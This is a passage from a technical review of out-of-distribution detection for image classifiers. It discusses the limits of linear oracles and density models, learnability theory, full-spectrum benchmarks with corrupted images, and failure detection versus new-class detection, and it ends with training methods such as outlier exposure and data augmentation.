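The oracle is only a linear classifier, so Li and colleagues go too far when they call its remaining error "irreducible" and write that no feature-based method can correctly detect the images concerned. If the ID features formed a ball and the OOD features formed a shell around it, no weighted sum of the features would separate them better than chance, but the distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances are also non-linear functions of the features, so they could in principle beat a linear oracle.

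In practice, the oracle consistently outperformed the best of six detectors on ImageNet-OOD when Li and colleagues compared them on networks of various sizes. Its AUROC is therefore a useful estimate of what detectors can achieve with these features, but it isn't a proven upper limit.

Labelling errors may also make the oracle look worse than it is. ImageNet-OOD probably contains some known objects, and Rozumnyi and colleagues found novel images making up 1.3% of ImageNet's validation set. A detector would lose points for judging such images correctly. These labelling errors could matter for a network whose remaining error is about 5%.

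The estimate also applies only to the final features of a trained network, and earlier layers may contain information that the last one loses. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, improved detection by combining several layers, although they also changed how the network was trained. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found more usable information in intermediate layers than in the last one on most of six datasets, but it classified shifted images rather than detecting new classes. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) tested individual layers for detection without task-specific training, and found that the best single intermediate layer gave only small and inconsistent gains over the final one. Earlier layers seem to help somewhat, mostly in combination, but there is little sign that they contain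 everything the final layer lacks.

### Why density models do not escape

Generative models seem to avoid these problems because they learn what the training images look like instead of how to tell classes apart. Some estimate a density p(x), which measures how likely an image x is under the training distribution, so a detector can flag images with a low p(x).

But a low p(x) is not the same as a high probability of being OOD. That probability also depends on q(x), the density of x among OOD images. If a share π of all images is OOD, Bayes' rule gives:

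P(OOD | x) = π q(x) / (π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x))

So the ratio q(x)/p(x) determines how suspicious an image is, and p(x) alone says nothing about the ratio.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers in place of images. ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD values follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The values 3 and −3 have the same low density under the ID distribution, so a detector that uses p(x) treats them alike. If half of all values are OOD, however, a 3 has a 98% chance of being OOD and a −3 has only a 0.03% chance.

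A less accurate model of the ID data can therefore be a better detector. The table shows the AUROC when the model is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the detector flags values that have low density under the model.

| Mean of the model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 85.5% |
| −1 | 91.9% |
| Towards −∞ | 92.1% |

Moving the model's mean to the left makes large positive values less likely under the model than large negative ones, which helps detect this particular OOD distribution. The same shift would badly hurt detection if the OOD values were centred on −2.

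Another weakness of density is that it depends on how we measure x. Recording brightness on a logarithmic scale changes p(x) and can change which of two images has the lower density. The ratio q(x)/p(x) stays the same because both densities change by the same factor. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that detectors should use this ratio on principle, not just to patch density models that fail. But calculating it requires an assumption about q(x), which nobody knows before deployment.

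A perfect density model can also be sensitive to differences that don't matter. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that tracks breeds will rate dogs as much more novel than cats. A model of only the frequencies of "dog" and "cat" would be better for detecting other animals. Someone has to decide which differences matter, because the density of the training images doesn't determine that.

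Experiments with real models show the same conflict between accuracy and detection:

- Li and colleagues modelled ResNet-50 features with one Gaussian per class, the model behind the Mahalanobis distance. As they replaced the measured covariance with a trivial one, the model fitted ID images less well, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily.
- They trained RealNVP density models of various sizes on photographs of faces and tested them on CIFAR-10. Detection eventually got worse as the models fitted the faces better.
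- A diffusion model trained on ImageNet failed badly on Textures when they used its training loss as the novelty score. It often reconstructed noisy pictures of textures accurately, although it had never trained on them.

In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) explain why reconstruction can fail in this way. They prove that the average error on OOD images minus the average error on ID images is the sum of two terms. The first depends on how much the two distributions differ and is never negative. The second is the difference in how hard the images are to denoise, and it is negative if the OOD images are easier. If it is negative enough to outweigh the first, the model reconstructs OOD images better, on average, than ID images.

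They also found that the internal features of diffusion models still contain useful information when the reconstruction error is misleading. Combining these features with the reconstruction error raised the average AUROC by about six points over the strongest earlier method on their main benchmark. A generative model can be useful for detection even if its density or reconstruction error is a poor score.

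Some researchers use typicality instead of density. In 10,000 dimensions, nearly all samples from a standard normal distribution lie about 100 units from the origin. The origin has the highest density of any point, but its distance from the centre, zero, is highly untypical. The average of its coordinates is also zero, which is typical for a sample. Li and colleagues conclude that using typicality also requires choosing which properties matter.

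### What learning theory can prove

All these experiments concern particular networks and datasets. Theorists have also studied when any method could learn to detect OOD data from ID examples alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues call detection learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error its family of decision rules allows as the number of ID examples grows. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration.

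Some images could come from either the ID or the OOD distribution. A blurred seal in the distance, for example, might be a sea lion or a fur seal. If an image is equally likely under both distributions, the best decision is to accept it when 1% of all images are OOD and to flag it when 90% are. ID examples contain no information about this percentage. In one of their main results, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable when the distributions overlap, provided that the percentage can take any value and that the detector is chosen from a family of rules that includes one with no errors on ID data and another with no errors on OOD data.

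"Not learnable" here means that no algorithm is guaranteed to approach the best possible error in every case. A detector could still do very well if only a few images are ambiguous.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar impossibility results for AUROC, even though AUROC doesn't depend on the percentage of OOD images. In the one-dimensional example, the ranking with the best AUROC treats larger values as more novel if the OOD values are centred on 2, and smaller values as more novel if they are centred on −2. The ID data are the same in both cases, so they can't show which ranking is right.

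Detection can be unlearnable even when ID and OOD data don't overlap. If OOD points can lie arbitrarily close to ID points, we can't tell from a finite sample whether the space between two examples is safe to accept. Fang and colleagues prove this for families of rules with limited complexity. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends the result to all possible rules.

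They also show that if a share α of the data is OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α). With 10% OOD data, this limit is 9%, barely better than the 10% error from accepting every input.

This changes if every OOD point is more than a known distance τ from every ID point. A detector can then accept everything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an OOD point, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples cover more of the ID region. Fang and colleagues define far-OOD detection by such a gap and prove that the nearest-neighbour method works in the limit under some further conditions.

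Garov and Chaudhuri examine several assumptions and distinguish two kinds of guarantee. Under the weaker one, the algorithm succeeds given enough examples, but the number it needs may depend on the ID distribution. Under the stronger one, the same number of examples is enough for every ID distribution the assumptions allow.

| Assumption | Eventual success | One sample size for all |
|---|---|---|
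| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and an ID or OOD density of known smoothness | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and a convex ID region | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| No overlap, a convex ID region and a continuous ID density | Yes | No |

The result on smooth densities is the most relevant to near-OOD detection because it doesn't require a gap between ID and OOD data. If the OOD density is zero throughout the ID region and can rise only gradually outside it, few OOD points can lie very close to ID points. A detector can then fairly safely accept a small enough area around each training example.

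These guarantees are difficult to apply to images. Nobody knows how wide the gap is between images of sea lions and fur seals, or how smooth the densities of the two classes are. The number of examples needed can also be enormous. If the ID region is ten times as wide as the gap, covering it takes roughly ten examples along a line, a hundred in a square and 10ⁿ in n dimensions. Real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pictures, which should reduce the number, but the theorems don't quantify the reduction.

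The negative results also have limits. Fang and colleagues write that some near-OOD tasks "may imply the overlap condition", but they leave open when near-OOD detection is feasible. Training can create overlap that isn't in the images. Clear photographs of dogs and cats don't overlap, but their features did in the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, and a post-hoc detector has only those features to work with.

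### A limit of the training task

The pictures often do show the difference, so the poor scores reflect what the network learned more than how difficult the problem is. Li and colleagues also write that OOD detection isn't "fundamentally difficult", and that a dog should clearly be distinguishable from cars and trucks. The fur seal images in NINCO support this view, since a ViT trained with a fur seal class recognised most of them.

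The best NINCO detector still accepted nearly all of them, although its network had learned the same class during pretraining. The final training on ImageNet-1K may have removed the relevant features, or irrelevant features may have outweighed them in the distance. Training a linear classifier on the final features, as in the oracle experiment, would help show which happened.

Training also appears to affect detection when the architecture stays the same. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 56 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, using 21 detectors and eight OOD datasets. Average detection performance varied between the networks, and accuracy on the known classes did not reliably predict it. *Domain Feature Collapse* reports that features from a pretrained network resolved the failures it had found in classifiers trained on a single kind of image. Changing the features can therefore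 remove an error that was irreducible with the original ones.

But training without labels doesn't guarantee the right features. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that detection must fail if what a network learns from unlabelled data is independent of the labels that define the ID classes. For example, a network might learn to recognise people regardless of their expression. If the known classes were "smiling" and "frowning", its features would be useless for detecting a look of surprise.

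## Mild corruptions and changes of style

A photograph of a sea lion in fog still shows a sea lion, so most benchmarks count it as in-distribution. If the classifier still recognises the animal, flagging the photograph is a false alarm that discards a correct answer. But the fog may make the classifier call the animal an otter, and then accepting the photograph means accepting a wrong answer. A stricter threshold accepts fewer wrong answers but discards more correct ones, so a detector that reacts strongly to fog isn't necessarily better or worse than one that hardly reacts.

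Most of the evidence comes from a few variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation photographs. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 of the classes. ImageNet-V2 is a new set of ordinary photographs of all 1,000 classes. These photographs differ from the originals only through small biases in selection.

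### False alarms on familiar classes

In OpenOOD's standard test, all the ID images are ordinary ImageNet photographs, so a detector is not penalised for flagging a known class in unusual conditions, such as sea lions in fog. Full-spectrum detection adds changed images of known classes to the ID side, and the detector must accept them while still flagging new classes. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) introduced this kind of test in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They objected that earlier benchmarks either left such images out or treated them as OOD, although machine learning mainly aims to generalise beyond the training data.

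In one of their benchmarks, a classifier learns to recognise COVID-19 from chest X-rays collected in the Valencia region of Spain. The detector should accept chest X-rays from other hospitals and flag bone X-rays and CT scans. In another, the classifier learns MNIST's handwritten digits, and the detector should accept house numbers from street photographs and flag pictures of clothes. The energy score failed completely on the digit benchmark, accepting every group of images.

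The paper's own score, SEM, is designed to remove the influence of style. It estimates the density of an image's final-layer features among the training images, which depends on both content and style. It also estimates the density of simple first-layer statistics, which mostly reflect style. If content and style are independent, the logarithm of the first density minus the logarithm of the second depends only on content. Yang, Zhou and Liu report large gains on their benchmarks, but the independence assumption often fails in photographs. Polar bears, for example, usually appear with snow.

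Zhang and colleagues extended full-spectrum detection to ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD 1.5. They added 10,000 images drawn evenly from ImageNet-C's 75 combinations of corruption and severity, along with all of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2. They kept the out-of-distribution classes the same, so any change in AUROC comes from the added in-distribution images.

The table shows near-OOD AUROC with a ResNet-50. SHE measures how much an image's features differ from those of the training images in each class. MOS trains the classifier with a two-level hierarchy that groups related classes.

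| Detector | Standard test | Full-spectrum test | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 60.79% | 15.2 |
| SHE | 73.78% | 61.21% | 12.6 |
| GradNorm | 72.96% | 62.70% | 10.3 |
| MOS | 72.85% | 66.17% | 6.7 |

Most of the detectors in the benchmark lost more than ten points. The ranking of these four is exactly reversed, so a detector's standard score is a poor guide to how well it handles changed images. Far-OOD scores also fell, from 85.2% to 72.3% for MSP and from 90.3% to 83.5% for GradNorm.

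A full-spectrum AUROC is the average of the AUROCs on ordinary and changed ID images, weighted by the number of each. MSP's AUROC is 76% on ordinary images and 61% on the full spectrum, so if half of the ID images were changed, its AUROC on those would be about 46%. MSP would then give a changed image of a known class a higher novelty score than a near-OOD image slightly more than half the time. Under the same assumption, the AUROC on changed images would be 49% for SHE and 59% for MOS.

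Not all of these flags would be harmful in practice. The classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.2% on the ordinary images to 54.4% on the full-spectrum ID images, so it had probably misclassified many of the flagged images. A system that passes flagged images to a person would benefit from those flags, but the full-spectrum AUROC counts them as errors.

Zhang and colleagues defend this rule partly on practical grounds. A system that withholds its answer whenever the detector flags an image wastes the classifier's ability to handle blur or unusual styles. The argument is convincing for images the classifier gets right, but it doesn't justify accepting those the classifier gets wrong.

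### Familiar objects that look newer than new ones

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21K to keep differences in style small. They compared its new classes directly with changed images of known classes. The table shows how often an ImageNet-OOD image got a higher novelty score than a changed image of a known class, averaged over 13 convolutional networks. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings of the known classes.

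| Detector | Against ImageNet-C | Against ImageNet-R | Against ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Maximum logit | 52.3% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| ViM | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

KNN rates a corrupted picture of a known class as more novel than a picture of a new class in about 60% of pairs. When the known classes appear as renditions or sketches, all nine detectors that Yang and colleagues tested rate the new class as more novel in less than half of pairs. MSP does best in every comparison, but it rates the new class as more novel in at most 55.5% of pairs. No threshold on any of these detectors' scores could flag most of the new classes without also flagging a large share of the changed images.

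With a ResNet-50, energy, ViM and ReAct detected renditions of known classes (ImageNet-R) better than photographs of new ones (ImageNet-OOD), even when both were similarly far from the training data. Yang and colleagues made this comparison to check whether the renditions were easier to detect only because they differed more from the training data overall. They measured each image's distance from its closest ImageNet image, using the features of a separate network trained without labels on other photographs, and divided each dataset into 100 groups by this distance. The result depends on the separate network's measure of distance, but it suggests that these scores respond more to a change of style than to a comparable change of content.

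Even a very mild change to an image can have a large effect on its novelty score. Yang and colleagues applied a simple zoom to a photograph of an ostrich. A ResNet-50 classified the photograph correctly both before and after the zoom. The table shows the share of ImageNet-OOD images that each score rated as more novel than the ostrich.

| Detector | Before the zoom | After the zoom |
|---|---|---|
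| MSP | over 99% | 95.3% |
| Energy | over 99% | 83.7% |
| ViM | over 99% | 61.6% |
| ReAct | over 99% | 61.4% |

The classifier's confidence fell only from about 100% to 98%. With ViM, any threshold that accepts the zoomed ostrich photograph also accepts 38% of the new-class images. A score can therefore change a lot while the classifier's answer hardly changes, though a single photograph can't show how common such large changes are.

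Yang and colleagues also tested seven detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so no image should be more familiar to it than any other, and the AUROC should be about 50%. It was about 50% for ImageNet-OOD, but above 50% for the most severe blur and below 50% for severe noise. The detectors therefore tended to rate blurred images as less familiar than clean ones, and noisy images as more familiar.

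This may happen because blur reduces the contrast between neighbouring pixels, which weakens the network's responses, while noise does the opposite. Whatever the cause, a high score for detecting blur doesn't prove that a detector has learned what ordinary photographs look like. The response to renditions must come from training, though, because untrained networks tended to rate ImageNet-R as familiar, whereas trained ones rate it as novel.

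### Wrong answers that pass

The most useful evidence on the opposite error would be a table showing, for each severity of corruption, how much accuracy the classifier loses and how well a detector picks out its mistakes. The large recent comparisons don't provide one. Zhang and colleagues pool all five severities, as do Yang and colleagues in their published averages. *Know When to Abstain* (2025), a paper on classifiers that may decline to answer, calls this kind of shift "underexplored".

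*SwordBench* (2026) provides partial evidence on accuracy. It tested CLIP on ImageNet-C and found that Gaussian noise noticeably reduced accuracy from severity 3 and shot noise from severity 4. Accuracy dropped most at severity 5, which the paper excluded from its later experiments because it alters images too drastically. Mild noise did little harm to CLIP's accuracy, so flagging it would mostly have produced false alarms.

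*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested classifiers that can decline to answer on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with similar corruptions. It compared them with an ideal system that always declines its wrong answers before any correct ones. If a classifier is right on 70% of images, the ideal system can answer 70% of them without a mistake. The real systems fell further behind this ideal as the corruption became more severe. The thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports the same finding in nearly the same words, so it is probably not independent evidence.

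The most detailed results on recent networks come from *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026), which groups the corruptions by type instead of severity. It measures how well 20 scores separate a classifier's wrong answers from its correct ones. The table shows MSP's AUROC, which here is the chance that a random misclassified image gets a higher score than a random correctly classified one.

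| Images | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 87.8% | 87.6% | 86.1% |
| Noise | 85.8% | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Blur | 85.3% | 82.8% | 83.9% |
| Weather | 86.0% | 84.9% | 82.0% |
| Digital effects | 85.5% | 84.5% | 82.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 82.7% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 68.4% | 55.4% | 66.9% |

MSP loses about two to five points on the corruptions, far less than in the full-spectrum test. Its confidence falls on corrupted images, but more on those the classifier gets wrong, so it still mostly ranks correctly classified images above misclassified ones. ImageNet-A is much harder. It consists of unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, which helps explain why MSP with a ResNet-50 is only slightly better than guessing.

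Even if the AUROC stays the same as images get worse, the system can accept more mistakes because the classifier makes more of them. Suppose the AUROC stays at 85.5% and the threshold accepts 95% of the correct answers. In the toy model with normally distributed scores, the system then accepts 56% of the wrong answers, however many there are.

| Classifier's accuracy | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
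|---|---|
| 80% | 13% |
| 60% | 28% |
| 40% | 47% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows, yet the accepted answers become much less reliable. In practice, a threshold chosen on clean images would probably accept fewer than 95% of the correct answers on corrupted images, because their scores shift too. The detector would then accept fewer mistakes but raise more false alarms.

Engineers can choose a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't extend to corrupted images. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) used 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images to choose thresholds that should keep the error rate among accepted answers below 5%. With a score based on the spread of the softmax probabilities, 85% of the test images were accepted, and the classifier got 2% of those wrong. The guarantee assumes that future images come from the same population as the 1,000, and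 fog, a dirty lens or a new camera would break that assumption.

### One image or a whole batch

Sometimes the purpose is to detect the change in conditions itself. Wang, Vaze and Han give the example of a car whose perception system has learned to recognise vehicles by day. At night the system may recognise the same kinds of vehicles less reliably, so a warning would be useful and flagging a changed image counts as a success.

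In their tests with a ResNet-50, the AUROC for separating ImageNet-C from ordinary ImageNet images was 64.6% with MSP and 68.1% with energy. For ImageNet-R, it was 80.5% with MSP and 87.0% with energy. Energy therefore separated renditions of known classes from ordinary photographs better than it separated the hard new classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, where its AUROC was 75.0%. In a full-spectrum test, energy's high score on ImageNet-R would count as a fault.

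A detector with an AUROC of 68% can't reliably judge a single image. In the toy model, a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images would flag only 16% of the corrupted ones. But night or a dirty lens affects many images in a row, so a system can average the scores of a batch. The random variation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of images, while the corruption shifts the average by the same amount regardless of batch size. With 25 corrupted images, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the shift about 95% of the time.

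This calculation assumes that the images are independent and all corrupted. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so 25 of them contain much less information than 25 separate photographs. If only one image in ten is corrupted, the shift in the average is a tenth as large, and the test needs about 2,500 images. A change in which classes appear could shift the average even without corruption. A batch test also can't identify which answers are wrong or detect a single fur seal among hundreds of sea lions.

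Batch averages also can't reliably show what has changed. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) examines several detectors on CIFAR-10 classifiers, using test sets that include corrupted images and new classes. Unlike OpenOOD, it counts both as OOD. The detectors separated most of these sets well from ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but the scores of the different sets overlapped heavily. Classifiers that used the scores to identify the kind of change did much worse.

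They also prove that no test based on a single score can distinguish every pair of distributions. If many different images share the same score, some can become more common and others rarer without changing how often that score occurs. The theorem explains why a different threshold can't solve the problem, though it doesn't show that blur and new species produce the same scores in practice. Jaziri and colleagues propose using several measurements from a diffusion model as it removes noise from an image. This helps because the right response depends on the kind of change. A corrupted image may need cleaning or discarding, while a new class may call for more training.

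### Blank frames

A camera fault or a covered lens can also produce an image that shows nothing. Such an image contains no known class and looks nothing like a photograph, so it should be easy to flag. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this with 17 sets of 400 simple synthetic images. They count a detector as failing a test if it accepts more than 10% of the set at a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images. The table shows the share of images accepted in three of the tests.

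| Network | Detector | Black | White | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| | Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, ViM and the Mahalanobis distance also accepted every black, white and grey image. Both are among the stronger detectors on natural photographs. The Mahalanobis distance with a pretrained ViT was the best detector on NINCO and passed all the tests shown here. But ViM, the Mahalanobis distance and the relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several synthetic tests on at least 21 of 26 networks.

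The results in the table are mostly 0% or 100% because the images in each test are almost identical, differing mainly in size and file format. A test on black images is therefore closer to one measurement than to 400. This also means a detector can fail on one narrow kind of image. With the pretrained ConvNeXt, ViM accepted all of the black images but only 0.5% of the images in a broader test of single-colour pictures.

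Blank images may have features close to the centre of the training features, which would give them ordinary distance scores, while MSP flags them because no class gets a high probability. But in another synthetic test, MSP accepted 60.5% of the images with the ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K.

A simple check for uniform brightness would catch a completely black picture without a neural network. The failures are worrying mainly because they suggest that a detector might accept other images it should reject. Good results on natural photographs of new classes evidently don't guarantee sensible scores on images unlike any photograph. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failed tests separately, since an average over many kinds of image could hide a complete failure on one of them.

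### Wrong answers or new classes

Researchers disagree about what a detector should look for. Advocates of failure detection say that it should flag any input that the classifier gets wrong. An image counts as ID if the classifier labels it correctly and as OOD if it doesn't. An image from a new class is always OOD under this rule, since every available label is wrong. A corrupted image of a sea lion is OOD only if the classifier fails to recognise it.

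In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel treated predicting errors and detecting OOD images as separate problems and proposed MSP as a baseline for both. Most later work tried to beat MSP at detecting OOD images. Yang and colleagues cite four papers from 2022 and 2023 that instead tested the newer scores on failure detection, and none found one that beat MSP.

Their own results are consistent with this. The table shows the AUROC of four scores under both rules, with ordinary ImageNet photographs as the known images and ImageNet-OOD as the new classes.

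| Detector | Detecting new classes | Detecting failures |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| Maximum logit | 80.5% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 82.5% |

The maximum logit beats MSP in one comparison and loses in the other because of known-class images that the classifier gets wrong. The new-class images are OOD under both rules, and Yang and colleagues found that the two scores rank them almost identically. They also found that MSP is slightly better at ranking correctly classified images as familiar, while the maximum logit ranks misclassified known-class images as more familiar than MSP does. This helps the maximum logit in a new-class test, where those images count as familiar because they show known classes, and hurts it in failure detection, where they count as errors.

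MSP tends to flag a dog whose breed is hard to name, while the maximum logit tends to accept it. If two similar breeds have logits of 15 and 14.5 and all other classes have much lower logits, the maximum logit is high but MSP is only 62%. If the classifier has chosen the wrong breed, flagging the image counts as a false alarm in a test of new-class detection but as correct in a test of failure detection.

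With invented but plausible figures, this effect is large enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose the classifier is right on 75% of 50,000 images from known classes, and the test includes ImageNet-OOD's 31,807 images from new classes.

| Chance of the higher novelty score | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| New class against correctly classified image | 88% | 87% |
| New class against misclassified image | 55% | 61% |
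| Misclassified against correctly classified image | 84% | 77% |
| Resulting AUROC for new classes | 79.8% | 80.5% |
| Resulting AUROC for failures | 86.9% | 84.2% |

The AUROC for new classes combines the first two rows, and the AUROC for failures combines the first and third. Both come very close to the measured results, even though the maximum logit is slightly worse here at separating new classes from correctly classified images. Its whole advantage comes from accepting images that the classifier gets wrong.

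MSP leads by more when corrupted images are included. With ImageNet-C as the known images and ImageNet-OOD as the new classes, the failure-detection AUROC was 80.8% for MSP, 75.5% for energy and 51.9% for nearest neighbours. Shin and Kim found the same pattern on a ViT-B/16, without any new classes. Averaged over corruptions, renditions and ImageNet-A, the AUROC was 85.4% for MSP, 49.4% for nearest neighbours and 42.3% for the Mahalanobis distance. A distance score that works well on new classes can therefore be useless for finding mistakes on known ones, even with a similar network.

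Combining a distance with MSP doesn't necessarily help either. In Gogulapati's experiment on clean CIFAR-10 images, MSP detected errors with an AUROC of 92.3%, compared with 82.2% for the distance to the predicted class's mean. A combination of two confidence scores reached 92.4%, but adding the distance lowered this to 88.1%. The experiment used one network and a deliberately simple distance, so it is weak evidence on its own.

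Shin and Kim's explanation is that most distances mainly measure how clearly an image belongs to one class, which MSP already reflects. They therefore removed the directions in which the features vary most and measured how unusual the remaining part was for the predicted class. Combining this with MSP gave small but consistent gains in average AUROC, of 0.1 to 0.9 points on three networks. They acknowledge that the method can't catch a wrong answer if the image's features are typical of the wrong class. A fur seal that the network represents as a sea lion would be an example.

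Defenders of new-class detection reply that finding new categories is useful in itself. A team that wants to extend a classifier needs to collect images of the classes it lacks, and a system that keeps learning needs to detect when something new has appeared. A failure detector would mix those images with the classifier's other errors, such as blurred sea lions and misclassified dogs. The definition of failure also depends on the classifier, so retraining the network can move the same image from OOD to ID.

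If a system only needs to flag labels that shouldn't be trusted, failure detection is the better target, and MSP is hard to beat. On ImageNet-OOD, the newer scores hardly beat MSP at detecting new classes either, though the case for a separate new-class detector is reasonable.

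## What narrows the gap, and at what cost

With MSP, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K has a near-OOD AUROC of 76.0%. Better training methods and scoring functions have raised this by about six points without extra images. Backbones trained on more data do much better on some test sets, but many of these backbones had the "novel" classes in their training data.

### Training on examples of novelty

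Outlier exposure adds a second set of training images, which show none of the known classes. The loss then has two terms:

loss = CE(known image, its label) + α · CE(outlier, equal probability for every class)

CE is cross-entropy, and α sets the weight of the outliers. The second term is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly across the classes, so training lowers the classifier's confidence on outliers. MSP can then flag images like them.

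Zhang and colleagues took their outliers for CIFAR from 597 ImageNet classes that appear in neither CIFAR nor Tiny ImageNet. For ImageNet-200, they used the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes. The table compares outlier exposure to MSP on an ordinary classifier.

| Benchmark | MSP, near / far | Outlier exposure, near / far | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% / 90.7% | 94.8% / 96.0% | 95.1% → 94.6% |
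| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% / 77.8% | 88.3% / 81.4% | 77.3% → 76.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% / 90.1% | 84.8% / 89.0% | 86.4% → 85.8% |

The near gain on CIFAR-100 is more than twice the far gain, probably because the outliers resemble one of the near sets. But three other methods that trained on the same images did not clearly beat MSP on CIFAR-100's near sets, where they scored between 77.1% and 81.0%. Zhang and colleagues tested no methods that train on outliers on ImageNet-1K, because it is hard to find training outliers that don't overlap with the test classes.

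Outlier exposure lowers accuracy by about half a point on ordinary photographs, but by much more on photographs that differ from the training data. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without the 597 outlier classes, then tested it on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on pictures of the same classes from two other collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% on these tests. Training a classifier to be unsure about a wide range of pictures seems to make it worse at recognising objects it knows when they appear in unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

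Part of this loss may be specific to the experiment. The STL-10 images and many of the CINIC-10 images come from ImageNet, as do the outliers, so the network may have learned to associate that source with novelty. This can't explain the loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

Another approach adds a class for outliers, so a classifier of cats and dogs gets a third option, "anything else". Li and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 whose known classes were keyboards and porcupines and whose "other" class contained cups and skyscrapers. They then showed it the remaining 96 classes of CIFAR-100. It put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but often missed hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. The extra class was therefore unreliable on near-OOD images, where it would have been most useful.

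Using example outliers only to choose a detector's settings can still tie it to those examples. In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) studied a version of the Mahalanobis distance that combines scores from four stages of a ResNet. They fitted the weight given to each stage's score once with SSB-hard and once with NINCO, and got clearly different weights, although both are near-OOD sets for the same classifier.

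### Distorting the training images

Data augmentation needs no outliers. It trains the classifier on altered copies of known images with their original labels, so the network learns to ignore the alterations. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. RandAugment applies random standard distortions, PixMix blends in complex artificial patterns, and StyleAugment repaints photographs in the style of artworks.

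| Training | MSP, near / far | ASH, near / far | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.02% / 85.23% | 78.17% / 95.74% | 76.18% |
| AugMix | 77.49% / 86.67% | 82.16% / 96.05% | 77.63% |
| RandAugment | 76.60% / 85.27% | 79.81% / 95.01% | 76.90% |
| PixMix | 76.86% / 85.63% | 78.92% / 92.17% | 77.44% |
| StyleAugment | 75.78% / 85.73% | 78.21% / 94.90% | 74.68% |

AugMix improves every number in the table, so its only drawback is that the network must be retrained. In the toy model with normally distributed scores, the rise from 76.0% to 82.2% lowers the miss rate at 95% acceptance from 74% to 63%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on varied images makes the network rely less on accidental cues, such as fine-grained patterns, which a novel image may also contain.

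It is unclear whether AugMix's gain with ASH generalizes. The four-point gain on ImageNet-1K comes from a single network. On ImageNet-200, where Zhang and colleagues averaged three training runs, AugMix raised ASH's near-OOD score by only half a point, from 82.4% to 82.9%.

AugMix also helps in the full-spectrum test, where it raised the SHE detector's near-OOD AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7% and the classifier's accuracy from 54.4% to 57.5%. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy under covariate shift, so augmentation is safer if changed images of known classes are common.

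### Larger backbones and more training data

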